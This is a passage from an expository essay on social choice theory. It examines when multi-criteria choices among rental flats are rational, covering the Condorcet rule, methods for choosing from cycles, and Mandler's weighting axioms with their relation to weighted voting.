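For the first result, suppose the choice function is rational. The relation it maximises is transitive and is the base relation, so the base relation is transitive. Conversely, suppose the base relation is transitive. We can go through the options in any finite menu one at a time, keeping the better of the current option and the next, or either one if they tie. By transitivity, the last option kept is at least as good as all the others. The menu therefore has a Condorcet winner, so the rule requires the chooser to choose exactly the Condorcet winners. These are the best options under the base relation, so the choice function is rational.

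For the second result, suppose the base relation has no cycle of strict wins. Then every finite menu contains an option that nothing else in the menu beats, by the argument given for the three flats. Because the base relation is complete, an unbeaten option at least ties with every rival, so it is a Condorcet winner. The rule again gives exactly the unbeaten options. Conversely, if there is a cycle, the menu of its members has no unbeaten option, so no relation accounts for the choice from it.

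The Condorcet rule is also necessary in both cases, because anyone who maximises a complete relation chooses exactly the options that no rival beats. On three flats, 39 choice functions obey the rule. The base relation has no cycle in 25 of them, the same count as for alpha with gamma in the previous section, and is transitive in 13, the same count as for the weak axiom. The other 14 have a cycle, which can run in two directions, with seven possible choices from the full menu for each direction.

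As options are added, the number of larger menus grows much faster than the number of pairs. Ten flats give 45 pairs and 968 larger menus. If a tenant obeys the rule and the 45 pairwise choices are transitive, they determine the choice from each of the 968 larger menus.

The restriction to finite menus matters because an infinite menu can have no best option, as when there is always another flat with slightly lower rent. Mandler avoids the problem by assuming finitely many two-category criteria. Options tie if they fall into the same category on every criterion, so N criteria produce at most 2ᴺ levels. Some available option is therefore always at the highest level present.

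### What goes wrong on a cycle

As we saw, any choice from a menu whose options form a cycle breaks alpha, so the chooser can decide only how to break it. The Condorcet rule can't guide that decision, because the menu has no Condorcet winner.

Suppose again that x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. A tenant who keeps only x breaks alpha once, in the menu {x, z}. A tenant who keeps all three breaks it in every pair. If alpha were all that mattered, it would be better to keep one flat, but other conditions favour keeping more:

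- Beta forces a three-way tie. If the tenant keeps x, then z must stay too, since the tenant takes z from {x, z}. If z stays, y must stay, since the tenant takes y from {y, z}.
- The Aizerman condition rules out keeping a single flat but allows two.
- Gamma imposes nothing on the choice, because no flat survives both of its pairs.

Any method for choosing from a cycle has to trade a definite answer against these forms of consistency.

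### Four ways to choose from a cycle

Adding a fourth flat, w, shows how the main methods differ. It is a slightly worse version of x, and all three criteria have equal weight.

| Flat | Monthly rent | Direct sun per day | Journey to work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | 800 | 1 hour | 25 minutes |
| w | 850 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| y | 900 | 5 hours | 40 minutes |
| z | 1,000 | 3 hours | 15 minutes |

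Flat x beats w on every criterion. The other votes are all two to one: x beats y, y beats z, z beats x, z beats w, and w beats y. Because no pair is tied, each method below picks the Condorcet winner alone whenever there is one, so the methods differ only on menus without one.

Brandt and Dong describe several of these methods with one procedure. It draws an arrow from the winner of each pair to the loser, removes enough arrows to break the cycles within the menu, and keeps the options that no remaining arrow points to. If the decision to remove an arrow depends only on the options in its cycle, the method satisfies gamma.

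**The top cycle** removes every arrow that lies on a cycle and keeps the options that are then unbeaten. These form the smallest group whose members all beat every option outside it. In the example, x beats w, w beats y, y beats z and z beats x, so the tenant keeps all four flats. The method satisfies beta, and so also gamma and the Aizerman condition. Brandt and Dong, building on work by Bordes in 1976, show that any choice function that satisfies beta and makes the same pairwise choices keeps every option in the top cycle, which here includes w.

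**The uncovered set** contains each option that, for every rival, beats either that rival or another option that beats the rival. Flat w loses to x and beats only y, which also loses to x. The tenant drops w and keeps x, y and z. Any option that is worse than another on every criterion is also dropped, since the better one beats everything the worse one beats.

The uncovered set satisfies gamma and the Aizerman condition but not beta. If x is unavailable, w, y and z form a cycle and the tenant keeps all three. When x returns, the tenant drops w but keeps the others. Since x is better than w in every way, this seems a good reason to give up beta.

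**Two-stage majority choice** always gives a single option. In Horan and Sprumont's *Two-Stage Majoritarian Choice* (2021), the options have a fixed order of priority. The chooser first removes every option that loses to one with higher priority, then takes the lowest-priority survivor, which beats all the other survivors.

Suppose the tenant gives priority to more expensive flats. The first stage removes x and w, because both lose to the more expensive z. In the second stage y beats z, so the tenant takes y, the cheapest flat that doesn't lose to a more expensive one. If the tenant instead compares the flats one at a time from cheapest to most expensive, keeping the winner each time, the choice is z, which loses to y. Horan and Sprumont prove that whenever the two procedures give different answers under the same priority, the two-stage choice beats the other procedure's choice.

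Two-stage choice satisfies gamma and a weakened version of the weak axiom. Under the weakened axiom, a chooser who takes x over y from the pair, and x from a large menu containing y, never takes y from a smaller menu made up of x, y and some of the large menu's other options. Horan and Sprumont show that their rules are the only ones that satisfy these two conditions and two more. One requires the choice to depend only on results between available options. The other requires the original choice to beat whatever the rule would choose if every pairwise result were reversed.

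The weakness of the method is that its choice can depend on the priority order. If the flats have priority in the order w, y, z, x, then w eliminates y, y eliminates z, and z eliminates x. The tenant takes w even though x is cheaper, sunnier and closer to work than w. Horan and Sprumont give essentially this example, and prove that the options a two-stage rule can choose under some priority order are exactly those in the top cycle.

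**Maximal lotteries** give each option a probability. Let m(u, v) be the weight of the criteria that favour u over v, minus the weight of those that favour v over u. A lottery with probabilities p is maximal if, for every option v in the menu,

Σᵤ pᵤ m(u, v) ≥ 0.

On average, an option drawn from the lottery at least ties with v, whichever v we pick. Brandl and Brandt therefore describe these lotteries as probabilistic versions of a weak Condorcet winner. A maximal lottery always exists, by a theorem John von Neumann proved in 1928 about two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Among the four flats, the maximal lottery picks x, y and z with probability one third each and never picks w.

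Unlike the other three methods, maximal lotteries use the size of each win. If the choice is only among x, y and z, and light has a weight of 3 and each other criterion a weight of 2, then x beats y by 1, y beats z by 3, and z beats x by 3. The lottery gives each flat a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so x and y get 3/7 each and z gets 1/7.

The underlying problem remains with a lottery. The tenant always takes z from {x, z}, so x has a probability of 0, but adding y raises it to 3/7. The extra option makes x more likely, much as it does when a chooser breaks alpha.

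### How much consistency can survive

Brandt and Harrenstein respond to cycles by having the chooser rank sets of options rather than single options. A choice function is set-rationalisable if, under some relation between sets, no other set from the same menu ranks above the chosen one. They prove that this holds exactly when the choices satisfy a condition called alpha-hat. Under this condition, if a menu shrinks but still contains every option the chooser kept, the chooser must keep exactly the same set.

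On the three-flat cycle, alpha-hat requires a three-way tie, so the method is consistent only because it leaves all three flats tied. A tenant who kept only x would have to keep x from {x, z}, and one who kept x and y would have to keep both from {x, y}.

Ties in pairwise comparisons cause a more serious problem. Brandt and Harrenstein prove that no voting method that elects exactly the weak Condorcet winners satisfies alpha-hat. For the merging tenant, for example, x ties with y, z beats y, and x beats z. The Condorcet rule picks x alone from all three flats, but the tenant keeps both x and y when z is removed. These preferences contain no cycle, so the Condorcet rule and alpha-hat can conflict even when a relation explains every choice.

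Methods that satisfy alpha-hat have to keep extra options in such cases. The top cycle keeps all three of the merging tenant's flats. The essential set, made up of the options with positive probability in some maximal lottery, keeps x and y. Where there are no ties, both methods satisfy alpha-hat without breaking the Condorcet rule. The bipartisan set is a version of the essential set that counts only which option wins each pair. *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions* (2020) argues that it is the best choice for anyone who wants this sort of consistency.

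Brandl and Brandt argue differently for maximal lotteries, based on what happens when the ballots or the list of candidates change. With criteria as the ballots, suppose a tenant splits the criteria into two groups and some lottery is acceptable under each. Population-consistency requires it to be acceptable under all the criteria together. Suppose instead that two flats in the same building are next to each other in every ranking. Composition-consistency requires the tenant to treat them as one flat when comparing them with the rest, and then to divide that flat's probability as if choosing between the two alone.

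They prove that maximal lotteries are the only method satisfying both conditions, given some mild background assumptions, such as that copying every ballot the same number of times doesn't change the result and that one extra ballot can always break a tie. The theorem needs an unlimited supply of possible options, and other methods also qualify when the supply is finite. Brandl and Brandt also prove that no method that returns only a set of options can satisfy both population-consistency and a weaker condition on near-identical options. This is some reason to take lotteries seriously, though a tenant may care less about adding up groups of criteria than about having a reason to rent one flat.

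Holliday and colleagues ask how decisive a method can be if it satisfies part of gamma. They use two conditions that apply when a new option is added and loses to one the chooser already keeps. The chooser must still keep the option that beat it, and must not keep more options than before. Any choice function that maximises a relation satisfies both conditions.

A voting method can satisfy both conditions while treating voters alike, treating candidates alike and electing a single winner from any two candidates who are not tied, but only if elections have at most five candidates. Holliday and colleagues found this exact limit with a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy a set of logical constraints. Their proof by hand needs seven candidates.

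A second theorem drops the limit on the number of options kept but requires a single winner whenever no two pairs have the same margin. With four or more options, no method can do this while also treating all voters equally, treating all options equally, and keeping the winner when a losing newcomer arrives. This explains why the top cycle and the uncovered set often keep several options, while more decisive methods such as minimax let a losing newcomer change the result.

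These theorems have less force for one person's criteria than for an electorate, because voters have a claim to equal treatment, while a tenant can reasonably give rent a special role. Holliday and colleagues point out that their first impossibility no longer holds if voters need not be treated equally. A voting method can then take one voter's ranking and elect the highest candidate on it that no lower candidate beats. If the rent ranking is used in place of that voter's, the tenant takes the cheapest flat that no more expensive flat beats, which is the two-stage rule with priority to more expensive flats. The tenant still violates alpha, taking y from all four flats but x from {x, y}.

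## Weighted voting and the axioms that generalise it

The Condorcet rule does not determine the choices from pairs. Mandler connects these choices to the criteria with three conditions, the weighting axioms. They keep some of the arithmetic of a weighted vote without using weights.

### Three axioms about sets of criteria

For two options x and y, let F(x, y) be the set of criteria that rank x above y. In the first table of flats, F(x, z) = {rent} and F(z, x) = {light, commute}. A criterion that ranks neither x nor y above the other belongs to neither F(x, y) nor F(y, x).

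Suppose the criteria in a set U favour option a, those in a set V favour option b, and the rest do not separate the two. Mandler calls U decisive against V if the chooser keeps a from every such pair. We can write this as U ▷ V. If the chooser is happy with either option, U ▷ V and V ▷ U both hold. The axioms are:

- Decisiveness: if the chooser keeps x from {x, y}, then F(x, y) ▷ F(y, x).
- Union: if U ▷ V and U′ ▷ V′, and U and U′ have no criterion in common, then U ∪ U′ ▷ V ∪ V′.
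- Subtraction: if U ▷ V, and every criterion in W belongs to both U and V, then U ∖ W ▷ V ∖ W.

Under decisiveness, the choice between two options depends only on which criteria favour each. If rent prevails over light and commute for one pair of flats, it prevails for every pair in which rent favours one flat and light and commute favour the other. Union lets us combine two wins into one, and subtraction lets us cancel criteria that appear on both sides.

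A weighted vote satisfies all three. Let w(U) be the total weight of the criteria in U, where all weights are nonnegative, and let U ▷ V when w(U) ≥ w(V). Decisiveness holds because the result depends only on the two sets. For union, adding the two inequalities gives w(U) + w(U′) ≥ w(V) + w(V′). The left side equals w(U ∪ U′) because U and U′ are disjoint. The right side is at least w(V ∪ V′) because a criterion in both V and V′ counts twice in the sum and once in the union. Subtraction follows by subtracting w(W) from both sides.

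The same calculation shows why the winning sets must be disjoint. With weights of 4 for rent, 3 for light and 2 for the commute, rent beats light and also beats the commute. If union applied here, rent would have to beat light and the commute together, but it loses to them by 4 to 5. Adding the two comparisons would count rent's weight twice, although it counts only once in the combined set. The losing sets may overlap, because that only reduces their combined weight.

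### A gap in the definition

These axioms come from the working paper of March 2018, which Mandler published in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* in 2020. The 2018 definition of "decisive against" unintentionally makes U ▷ V true whenever U and V overlap, whatever the chooser does. No criterion can rank a above b and also b above a, so the situation that the definition describes never arises for overlapping sets. With three criteria, U and V overlap in 37 of the 64 ways to choose them.

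Under Subtraction, these vacuous truths constrain real choices. Suppose rent, light and commute have one vote each. Flats a and b cost the same, but b is lighter and closer to work, so the tenant chooses b by two votes to none. Since {rent} and {rent, light, commute} overlap, the first set is automatically decisive against the second. Subtracting rent from both makes the empty set decisive against {light, commute}, so the tenant would have to keep a as well as b, though no criterion favours a. Ordinary majority voting therefore violates the axiom, despite Mandler's remark that weighted voting easily satisfies all three.

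The same trick works for any two options that share a category on some criterion, since we can add that criterion to both sides and then subtract it. Taken literally, the axioms therefore force a tie between any two such options. If every criterion has two categories and there are at least three kinds of option, the chooser must be indifferent between all of them. Suppose x and z differ on every criterion, and y is a third kind of option. Then y shares a category with x on some criterion and with z on another, so it ties with both. Pairwise choices are transitive by Mandler's theorem, so x ties with z too.

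Limiting the definition to disjoint sets would not fix this. After we apply union, the combined winners and losers usually overlap, and Mandler's proof of transitivity depends on subtracting what they share. Disjoint sets can also satisfy the definition vacuously, if no two available options produce those winners and losers.

To fix this, we treat ▷ as a relation given in advance on all pairs of sets of criteria, overlapping or not. It must satisfy union and subtraction, and the chooser must keep x from {x, y} exactly when F(x, y) ▷ F(y, x). A weighted vote gives such a relation, because we can compare the total weights of any two sets. The earlier proof still works. From here on, we use the weighting axioms in this sense.

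### Rules that pass and rules that fail

Mandler's example of a more complex rule that satisfies the axioms is a hierarchy of groups of criteria. The most powerful group takes a weighted vote, and if it ties, the next group votes, and so on. Suppose a tenant first consults rent and commute, with one vote each. If they disagree or neither favours a flat, the tenant turns to light, with two votes, and storage, with one. If we combine two line-ups whose winning sides share no criteria, the first group that isn't tied still decides for the winners. A criterion that ends up on both sides cancels within its own group.

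For choices from pairs, however, this rule is equivalent to a weighted vote. If rent and commute have a weight of 4 each, light 2 and storage 1, any lead in the first group is worth at least 4, while the weights in the second group total only 3. With finitely many criteria, we can always choose weights large enough that any lead in one group outweighs all the lower groups combined.

Mandler gives an example of a rule that violates decisiveness by letting different criteria decide different pairs. Suppose rent favours x over y and a over b, while light favours y over x and b over a. A tenant lets rent decide between x and y, which are both in the suburbs, and light decide between a and b, which are both in the centre, and so chooses x and b. But decisiveness requires that if rent prevails over light in the suburbs, it also prevails in the centre. Mandler compares such rules to Sen's work on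 liberalism, in which each person has the final say over some private matter. The tenant's rule is sensible, so its failure suggests a limit on what the axioms cover.

Under decisiveness, as under the weighted vote, the size of a difference on a criterion does not matter. This is restrictive when the criterion has many categories, but not when it has two, because then all differences are the same size.

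A more cautious tenant satisfies decisiveness but breaks the other axioms. This tenant rejects a flat only if no criterion favours it and at least one favours the other flat. So {rent} ▷ {light}, and {light} ▷ {rent, commute}. The sets on the left are disjoint, so by union {rent, light} ▷ {rent, light, commute}, and by subtraction the empty set is decisive against {commute}. The tenant should therefore keep a flat that differs from the other only in having a longer commute, which the rule forbids.

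However, the axioms do not require a criterion to count in favour of the option it ranks higher. A tenant who has a single criterion and always takes the flat it ranks lower satisfies all three. Ruling this out requires a further axiom, that each criterion prevails when no other criterion opposes it.

### Five criteria without weights

Even with that addition, the axioms do not guarantee that weights exist. The reason comes from probability theory. Bruno de Finetti proposed rules for ordering events from less to more likely. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed in 1959 that, with five or more elementary events, some orderings that satisfy these rules do not come from any numerical probabilities (recounted in Conder and Slinko, 2004). The same construction works here, with criteria in place of elementary events and weights in place of probabilities.

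Suppose there are five two-category criteria, a to e, and 32 flats, one for each combination of better and worse. We write abd for the set {a, b, d}. Weights of 4, 1, 2, 3 and 6 make all four comparisons in the table exact ties. We then lower the weights of a, b and d by a quarter each.

| Comparison | Weights 4, 1, 2, 3, 6 | Weights 3.75, 0.75, 2, 2.75, 6 | Tenant's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
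| a against bd | 4 to 4 | 3.75 to 3.5 | a |
| cd against ab | 5 to 5 | 4.75 to 4.5 | cd |
| be against ad | 7 to 7 | 6.75 to 6.5 | be |
| abd against ce | 8 to 8 | 7.25 to 8 | abd |

The tenant follows the adjusted weights for every pair of flats except one. When one flat is better on exactly a, b and d and the other on exactly c and e, the tenant chooses the first, although it has the smaller total. *Additive Representability of Finite Measurement Structures* (Slinko, 2007) contains a five-element example with the same four comparisons as the table, under different labels.

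No weights produce all four choices. They would have to satisfy

a > b + d,
c + d > a + b,
b + e > a + d,
a + b + d > c + e.

The left sides and the right sides both add up to 2a + 2b + c + 2d + e, so this sum would have to be greater than itself.

The weighting axioms nevertheless hold. Let ▷ follow the adjusted weights for all pairs of sets, except that abd is decisive against ce and ce is not decisive against abd. These two sets together contain all five criteria and share none, so subtraction never leads to or from this comparison.

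Union could fail in two ways. First, it could force ce ▷ abd. For that, c and e would each have to beat part of abd, and the two parts together would have to cover it. This is impossible because c outweighs only b, and e, with weight 6, does not outweigh ad, with 6.5. Second, Union could combine abd ▷ ce with another win to force a result that contradicts the weights. The winning criteria in that other win would have to come from c and e. If c beats b, the result is abcd ▷ bce, which matches the weights, 9.25 to 8.75. If e wins alone, the hardest case is a win over ab, which gives abde ▷ abce and also matches the weights, 13.25 to 12.5. If c and e win together, the winning side of the result has all five criteria.

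The axioms miss the contradiction because union counts each criterion in the losing sets only once. In the first three comparisons the winning sets are a, cd and be, which are disjoint, so we can combine them. Together, the losing sets contain a, b and d twice each. Adding weights would give a + b + c + d + e > 2a + 2b + 2d, and so c + e > a + b + d, which is the opposite of the tenant's fourth choice. Union gives only abcde ▷ abd, which subtraction reduces to ce ▷ ∅. This is true but doesn't contradict the fourth choice.

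The tenant is still rational in the technical sense. No flat has a total between 7.25 and 8, so the two flats are neighbours in the ranking by weight, and the tenant has only swapped them. If the tenant obeys the Condorcet rule, the swapped ranking accounts for the choice from every menu. The original weights of 4, 1, 2, 3 and 6 also never reverse any of the tenant's preferences, though they tie some flats that the tenant ranks. No such example exists with four or fewer criteria, at least for tenants without ties. Slinko reports that every strict order on the subsets of up to four elements can be represented by weights, provided that each element counts positively and that adding the same elements to both sides never changes a comparison.

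### The conditions that do guarantee weights

To guarantee that weights exist, we need to count how often each criterion wins and loses. A list of comparisons U₁ ▷ V₁, U₂ ▷ V₂ and so on, with repeats allowed, is balanced if every criterion appears in as many of the winning sets Uᵢ as of the losing sets Vᵢ. The cancellation conditions require every comparison in a balanced list to be a tie. Dana Scott used nearly this form in 1964.

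Weights imply cancellation. In a balanced list the winning sets have the same total weight as the losing sets, so if one winner had more weight than its opponent, another would have less.

For the converse, suppose that for any two sets at least one is decisive against the other, and that each criterion alone is decisive against the empty set. We can turn each comparison into a row of numbers, with +1 for each criterion in the winning set, −1 for each in the losing set, and 0 for the rest. The comparison of cd with ab becomes (−1, −1, +1, +1, 0). We want weights that make the weighted sum of every row at least zero, and above zero for every strict win.

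By the theorem of the alternative for linear inequalities, either such weights exist, or we can multiply the rows by non-negative numbers, with a positive number on at least one strict win, so that they add up to zero. Since the rows contain only whole numbers, we can choose whole-number multipliers. Repeating each comparison as many times as its multiplier then gives a balanced list that includes a strict win, which violates cancellation. So the weights exist, and they are non-negative because each criterion beats or ties with the empty set.

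Fishburn (1973) uses the same argument in *The Theory of Social Choice* to characterise weighted majority voting between two alternatives. His condition of strong duality requires that, in any series of votes in which each voter supports x as often as y, x wins at least once if and only if y does. A rule has weights exactly when it satisfies strong duality and two mild conditions, that more support never hurts and that unanimous support wins.

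Fishburn's condition excludes some familiar rules. Suppose a tenant with three criteria prefers one flat to another only if more than half of all the criteria favour it, and otherwise accepts either. Flat x wins when rent and light favour it and the commute opposes it. Now add three pairs in which only one criterion takes a side: rent against x, light against x, and the commute for x. These are all ties, because one criterion out of three is not a majority. Across the four pairs, each criterion supports x once and opposes it once, so under any weights the total support for x would equal the total opposition. But x wins one comparison and loses none, so no weights can reproduce the rule.

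Slinko's survey attributes the general theorem to Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg. Guaranteeing that weights exist takes infinitely many cancellation conditions, since no finite selection covers every number of criteria. For a fixed number, a finite check is enough. Suppose there are no ties, and adding the same criteria to both sides never changes a comparison. If no weights reproduce the comparisons for five criteria, a balanced list with at most four different comparisons always shows this. For six criteria, the list needs at most five different comparisons, and for n criteria at most n + 1. Fishburn conjectured that the limit was always n − 1, but Conder and Slinko found an order for seven criteria where the list must have at least seven different comparisons.

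Simpler conditions can be enough if the chooser's output contains more information than a yes or no. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, study rules that assign an outcome, such as a forecast, to each group of models or experts. They require the outcome for two disjoint groups together to be a weighted average of the two groups' outcomes. This condition resembles union, but it leads to a rule in which models or experts are ranked in tiers, with fixed weights within each tier, and only the members of the highest tier present affect the outcome.

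An average shows how much weight each side had, whereas a vote shows only which side won. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi also need the outcomes to vary in more than one dimension, because in one dimension the averaging condition can hold without consistent weights. Suppose three forecasters predict 0, ½ and 1. Each neighbouring pair combines to its midpoint, which suggests equal weights, but the two extremes combine to 3/8, which suggests weights of 5 to 3. Every combined forecast can still lie between those of its parts, as the averaging condition requires.

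### What a weight measures

Where weights exist, many different sets of weights can give the same rule. Fishburn gives (4, 3, 2), (11, 9, 3) and (100, 97, 96) as weights for one rule. In each set the first criterion outweighs the second, the second outweighs the third, and any two together outweigh the remaining one. Apart from relabelling, there are only eleven different weighted votes on three criteria.

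A tenant's three criteria can differ considerably in their effect on the result even when their weights are almost equal, such as 100, 97 and 96. Fishburn measures a criterion's effect by counting the combinations of the other criteria's verdicts in which it can change the result. The other two criteria can each favour x, favour y or abstain, which makes nine cases. With the tenant's weights, the first criterion can change the result in seven of them, the second in five and the third in three, so their shares of the total are about 47, 33 and 20 per cent. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the counts are nine, three and one, and the first criterion's share is 69 per cent. Fishburn notes that the measure treats all cases as equally likely.

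### Trading criteria between winning sets

A chooser can also use weights to decide whether to accept a single option. For example, a tenant might accept a flat if the total weight of the criteria it meets reaches some quota. Voting theorists call such a rule a weighted voting game, with voters in place of criteria, and call a set of voters whose total weight reaches the quota a winning coalition.

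Alan Taylor and William Zwicker found the counterpart of cancellation for these games, which they call trade robustness. A game is trade robust if the coalitions in any list of winning coalitions can exchange members in any way and at least one of them will still be winning. If adding a member never turns a winning coalition into a losing one, the game is trade robust exactly when it can be represented by weights and a quota.

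Suppose a tenant accepts any flat that is either cheap and light or quiet and close to work. Swapping "cheap" and "quiet" between these two winning sets gives {quiet, light} and {cheap, close}, and neither is enough for the tenant. No weights and quota can represent this rule, because the swap leaves the total weight of the two sets unchanged. If both sets reached the quota before the swap, at least one must reach it afterwards.

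Trades have to involve lists of coalitions for the same reason that cancellation needs long lists. A rule can pass the test for every trade between two coalitions and still fail when more coalitions trade at once.

### Equal weights

The best-known theorem of this kind concerns the simplest weights. In 1952 Kenneth May showed that a rule for deciding between two alternatives is simple majority voting if and only if it satisfies three conditions. Fishburn names them as follows:

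- Anonymity: it does not matter which voters support which alternative, only how many.
- Duality: if every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
- Strong monotonicity: if x wins or ties, and one voter then moves towards x, x wins outright.

By anonymity, the result depends only on the number of votes on each side. If the numbers are equal, switching everyone's vote leaves them equal, so by duality the result must be a tie. If one vote for x is then added, x wins by strong monotonicity. Further votes for x cannot change this, so the side with more votes always wins.

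If we treat the criteria alike, the weighting axioms also let us compare disjoint sets of criteria by size. Suppose any two single criteria tie, and each criterion strictly beats the empty set. If U and V are disjoint and U is at least as large, we can match each member of V with a different member of U. Each matched pair ties, and any members of U left over beat the empty set. Each comparison uses a different member of U, so union gives U ▷ V.

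We must also show that the larger set wins outright. Suppose U has more members than V, but V ▷ U. Let U₀ be a subset of U with as many members as V. Then U₀ ▷ V, and combining this with V ▷ U gives U₀ ∪ V ▷ U ∪ V. Subtracting the shared criteria leaves the empty set decisive against the rest of U. If more than one criterion remains, the set of all but one of them is decisive against the empty set, so another union and subtraction leave the empty set decisive against a single criterion, which contradicts our assumption. So the weighting axioms guarantee weights when the criteria are equal, and the five-criteria example depends on the criteria having different importance.

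Anonymity is a natural requirement when the voters are citizens, but a tenant has no reason to give light and storage equal weight. Fishburn shows that we can replace it with a condition that does not mention equality. If x wins and one of its supporters abstains, the result may become a tie but not a win for y. Together with duality and strong monotonicity, this condition implies simple majority. The tenant may find it no more appealing than anonymity, since it prevents any criterion from being so important that removing its vote would reverse the choice. A tenant who cares mostly about rent therefore has a reason to use unequal weights.

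In *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule*, Balinski and Laraki (2017) challenge majority rule even when there are only two candidates. Their axioms parallel May's but start from evaluations of the candidates instead of a comparison between them.

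## When a weighted vote of criteria is transitive

Under the Condorcet rule, choices are rational exactly when the pairwise choices are transitive. So a tenant who compares flats in pairs by weighted vote chooses rationally exactly when the vote is transitive. If the criteria can rank the flats in any order, transitivity is guaranteed only when one criterion outweighs all the others put together. If every criterion has just two categories, the vote is transitive whatever the weights.

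### Strict rankings

Suppose there are at least three options and every criterion ranks them without ties. The weighted vote is transitive for every possible set of rankings if and only if one criterion holds more than half of the total weight.

If one criterion has more than half of the weight, it wins every vote, so the result is always that criterion's ranking, which is transitive.

For the other direction, suppose that no criterion holds more than half the total weight. We need to find rankings that make the vote intransitive, and there are two cases.

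In the first case, some group of criteria holds exactly half of the weight. Let this group rank the options x, y, z and all the other criteria rank them z, x, y. Every criterion puts x above y, so x beats y. The other two votes are ties, because the sides have equal weight. So y is at least as good as z, and z is at least as good as x, but y loses to x.

In the second case, no group holds exactly half, so each criterion holds less than half. List the criteria in any order and add up their weights until the total passes half. Call the criterion that takes it past half the pivot. The criteria before the pivot weigh less than half, and so does the pivot. The criteria after it also weigh less than half, because the rest of the list already has more. Now choose the rankings as follows:

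- Criteria before the pivot: x, y, z
- The pivot: y, z, x
- Criteria after the pivot: z, x, y

These are the rankings that produced the original cycle. Each group has less than half the weight, so the other two together outweigh it, and the vote forms the same cycle. If there are more than three options, we can put the rest at the bottom of every ranking.

Suppose five criteria have weights 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Half of the total is 7.5, and the running total passes it at the second criterion. The first criterion weighs 5, the second weighs 4 and the last three together weigh 6, so any two of these groups outweigh the third.

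If the criteria can also rank options as equal, the condition becomes stricter. A criterion that ranks all the flats equal has no effect, so one of the others must hold more than half of the remaining weight. This has to be true whichever criteria drop out, so each criterion must outweigh all the lighter ones combined. Weights of 4, 3 and 2 fail this condition because 3 and 2 add up to more than 4. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 satisfy it, and the heaviest criterion that separates two flats then decides between them.

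A weighted vote that has to work for any rankings is therefore hardly a vote. The tenant can either accept that the vote will sometimes fail, which may be reasonable if cycles are rare among the flats on the market, or restrict the kinds of criteria used.

### Two categories

Suppose every criterion has just two categories, better and worse. Mandler shows that the weighted vote then amounts to scoring each option by the total weight of the criteria that put it in the better category.

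Let uᵢ(x) be wᵢ if criterion i puts x in the better category, and 0 otherwise. Then

wᵢsᵢ(x, y) = uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y).

To check this, note that if x is in the better category and y in the worse one, both sides equal wᵢ. If it is the other way round, both sides equal −wᵢ. If x and y share a category, both sides are 0. Adding up over all the criteria gives

w₁s₁(x, y) + … + w_N s_N(x, y) = T(x) − T(y),

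where T(x) = u₁(x) + … + u_N(x) is the total for x. So x is at least as good as y exactly when T(x) ≥ T(y). Comparing numbers is transitive, so the vote is transitive too, and with the Condorcet rule the choice function is rational.

We can apply this to the flats x, w, y and z by giving the tenant a cutoff for each attribute. The weights are 4 for rent, 3 for light and 2 for the commute. With strict rankings, they gave a cycle among x, y and z.

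| Flat | Rent at most 900 | At least 2 hours of sun | Journey at most 30 minutes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x (800, 1 hour, 25 minutes) | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| w (850, 30 minutes, 30 minutes) | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| y (900, 5 hours, 40 minutes) | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| z (1,000, 3 hours, 15 minutes) | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The tenant ranks y first, x and w tied for second, and z last. The pairwise votes match this ranking. For example, y is better than x on light, x is better on the commute, and they tie on rent, so y wins 3 to 2.

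Flat x is better than w in every respect, but this ranking makes the tenant indifferent between them because they fall on the same side of every cutoff. With equal weights all four flats would tie, since each passes two tests. The result also depends on the cutoffs. If the rent limit were 850, y would drop to 3, and x and w would come first.

The cutoffs must also stay the same from menu to menu. Suppose the tenant counts a flat as cheap if its rent is below the average for the flats on offer, and treats light and the commute the same way. Each criterion still sorts any full menu into two categories. But when only two flats are on offer, the cheaper one is always below the average, so each pairwise vote is the same as with strict rankings, and the cycle returns.

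When the weights are equal, an option's total is the number of criteria it satisfies. This is the same as approval voting, in which voters approve as many candidates as they like and the candidate with the most approvals wins. Duddy, Piggins and Zwicker (2014), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations*, point out that such a ballot contains the same information as a ranking with two categories. They study a different problem, in which the result must also be a division into two groups, such as a higher and a lower set of school students. Their rule puts an option in the higher group if its total is above the average total. In the table the average is 6, so y would be in the higher group, z in the lower one, and x and w on the boundary. If z went off the market, the average would rise to 6⅓, and x and w would fall into the lower group. The order of the remaining totals would not change, so a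 tenant who only wants the best flat should use the totals and not the groups.

### The general theorem

Mandler proves that a choice function is rational if every criterion has two categories and the function satisfies the weighting axioms and the Condorcet rule. The theorem does not require weights, so it covers the tenant with five criteria whose choices no weights could reproduce.

The proof concerns any three options x, y and z. A two-category criterion that puts all three in the same category has no effect on choices among them. Every other two-category criterion belongs to one of six groups, each named after the options that its criteria put in the better category.

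| Group | Better category | Worse category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | x | y, z |
| Y | y | x, z |
| Z | z | x, y |
| XY | x, y | z |
| XZ | x, z | y |
| YZ | y, z | x |

The criteria that favour x over y are those that put x in the better category and y in the worse one, which are the groups X and XZ. Working through the pairs in this way gives

- F(x, y) = X ∪ XZ and F(y, x) = Y ∪ YZ,
- F(y, z) = Y ∪ XY and F(z, y) = Z ∪ XZ,
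- F(x, z) = X ∪ XY and F(z, x) = Z ∪ YZ.

Suppose the chooser keeps x from {x, y} and y from {y, z}. We need to show that they keep x from {x, z}. By decisiveness,

X ∪ XZ ▷ Y ∪ YZ and Y ∪ XY ▷ Z ∪ XZ.

The two winning sets have no criterion in common, so we can apply union:

X ∪ XZ ∪ Y ∪ XY ▷ Y ∪ YZ ∪ Z ∪ XZ.

The groups Y and XZ appear on both sides. Subtraction removes them and leaves

X ∪ XY ▷ Z ∪ YZ.

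This is F(x, z) ▷ F(z, x), so the chooser keeps x from {x, z}. The base relation is therefore transitive. As noted earlier, finitely many two-category criteria produce finitely many levels, so every menu has a Condorcet winner. Under the Condorcet rule, the chooser then picks the Condorcet winners from each menu.

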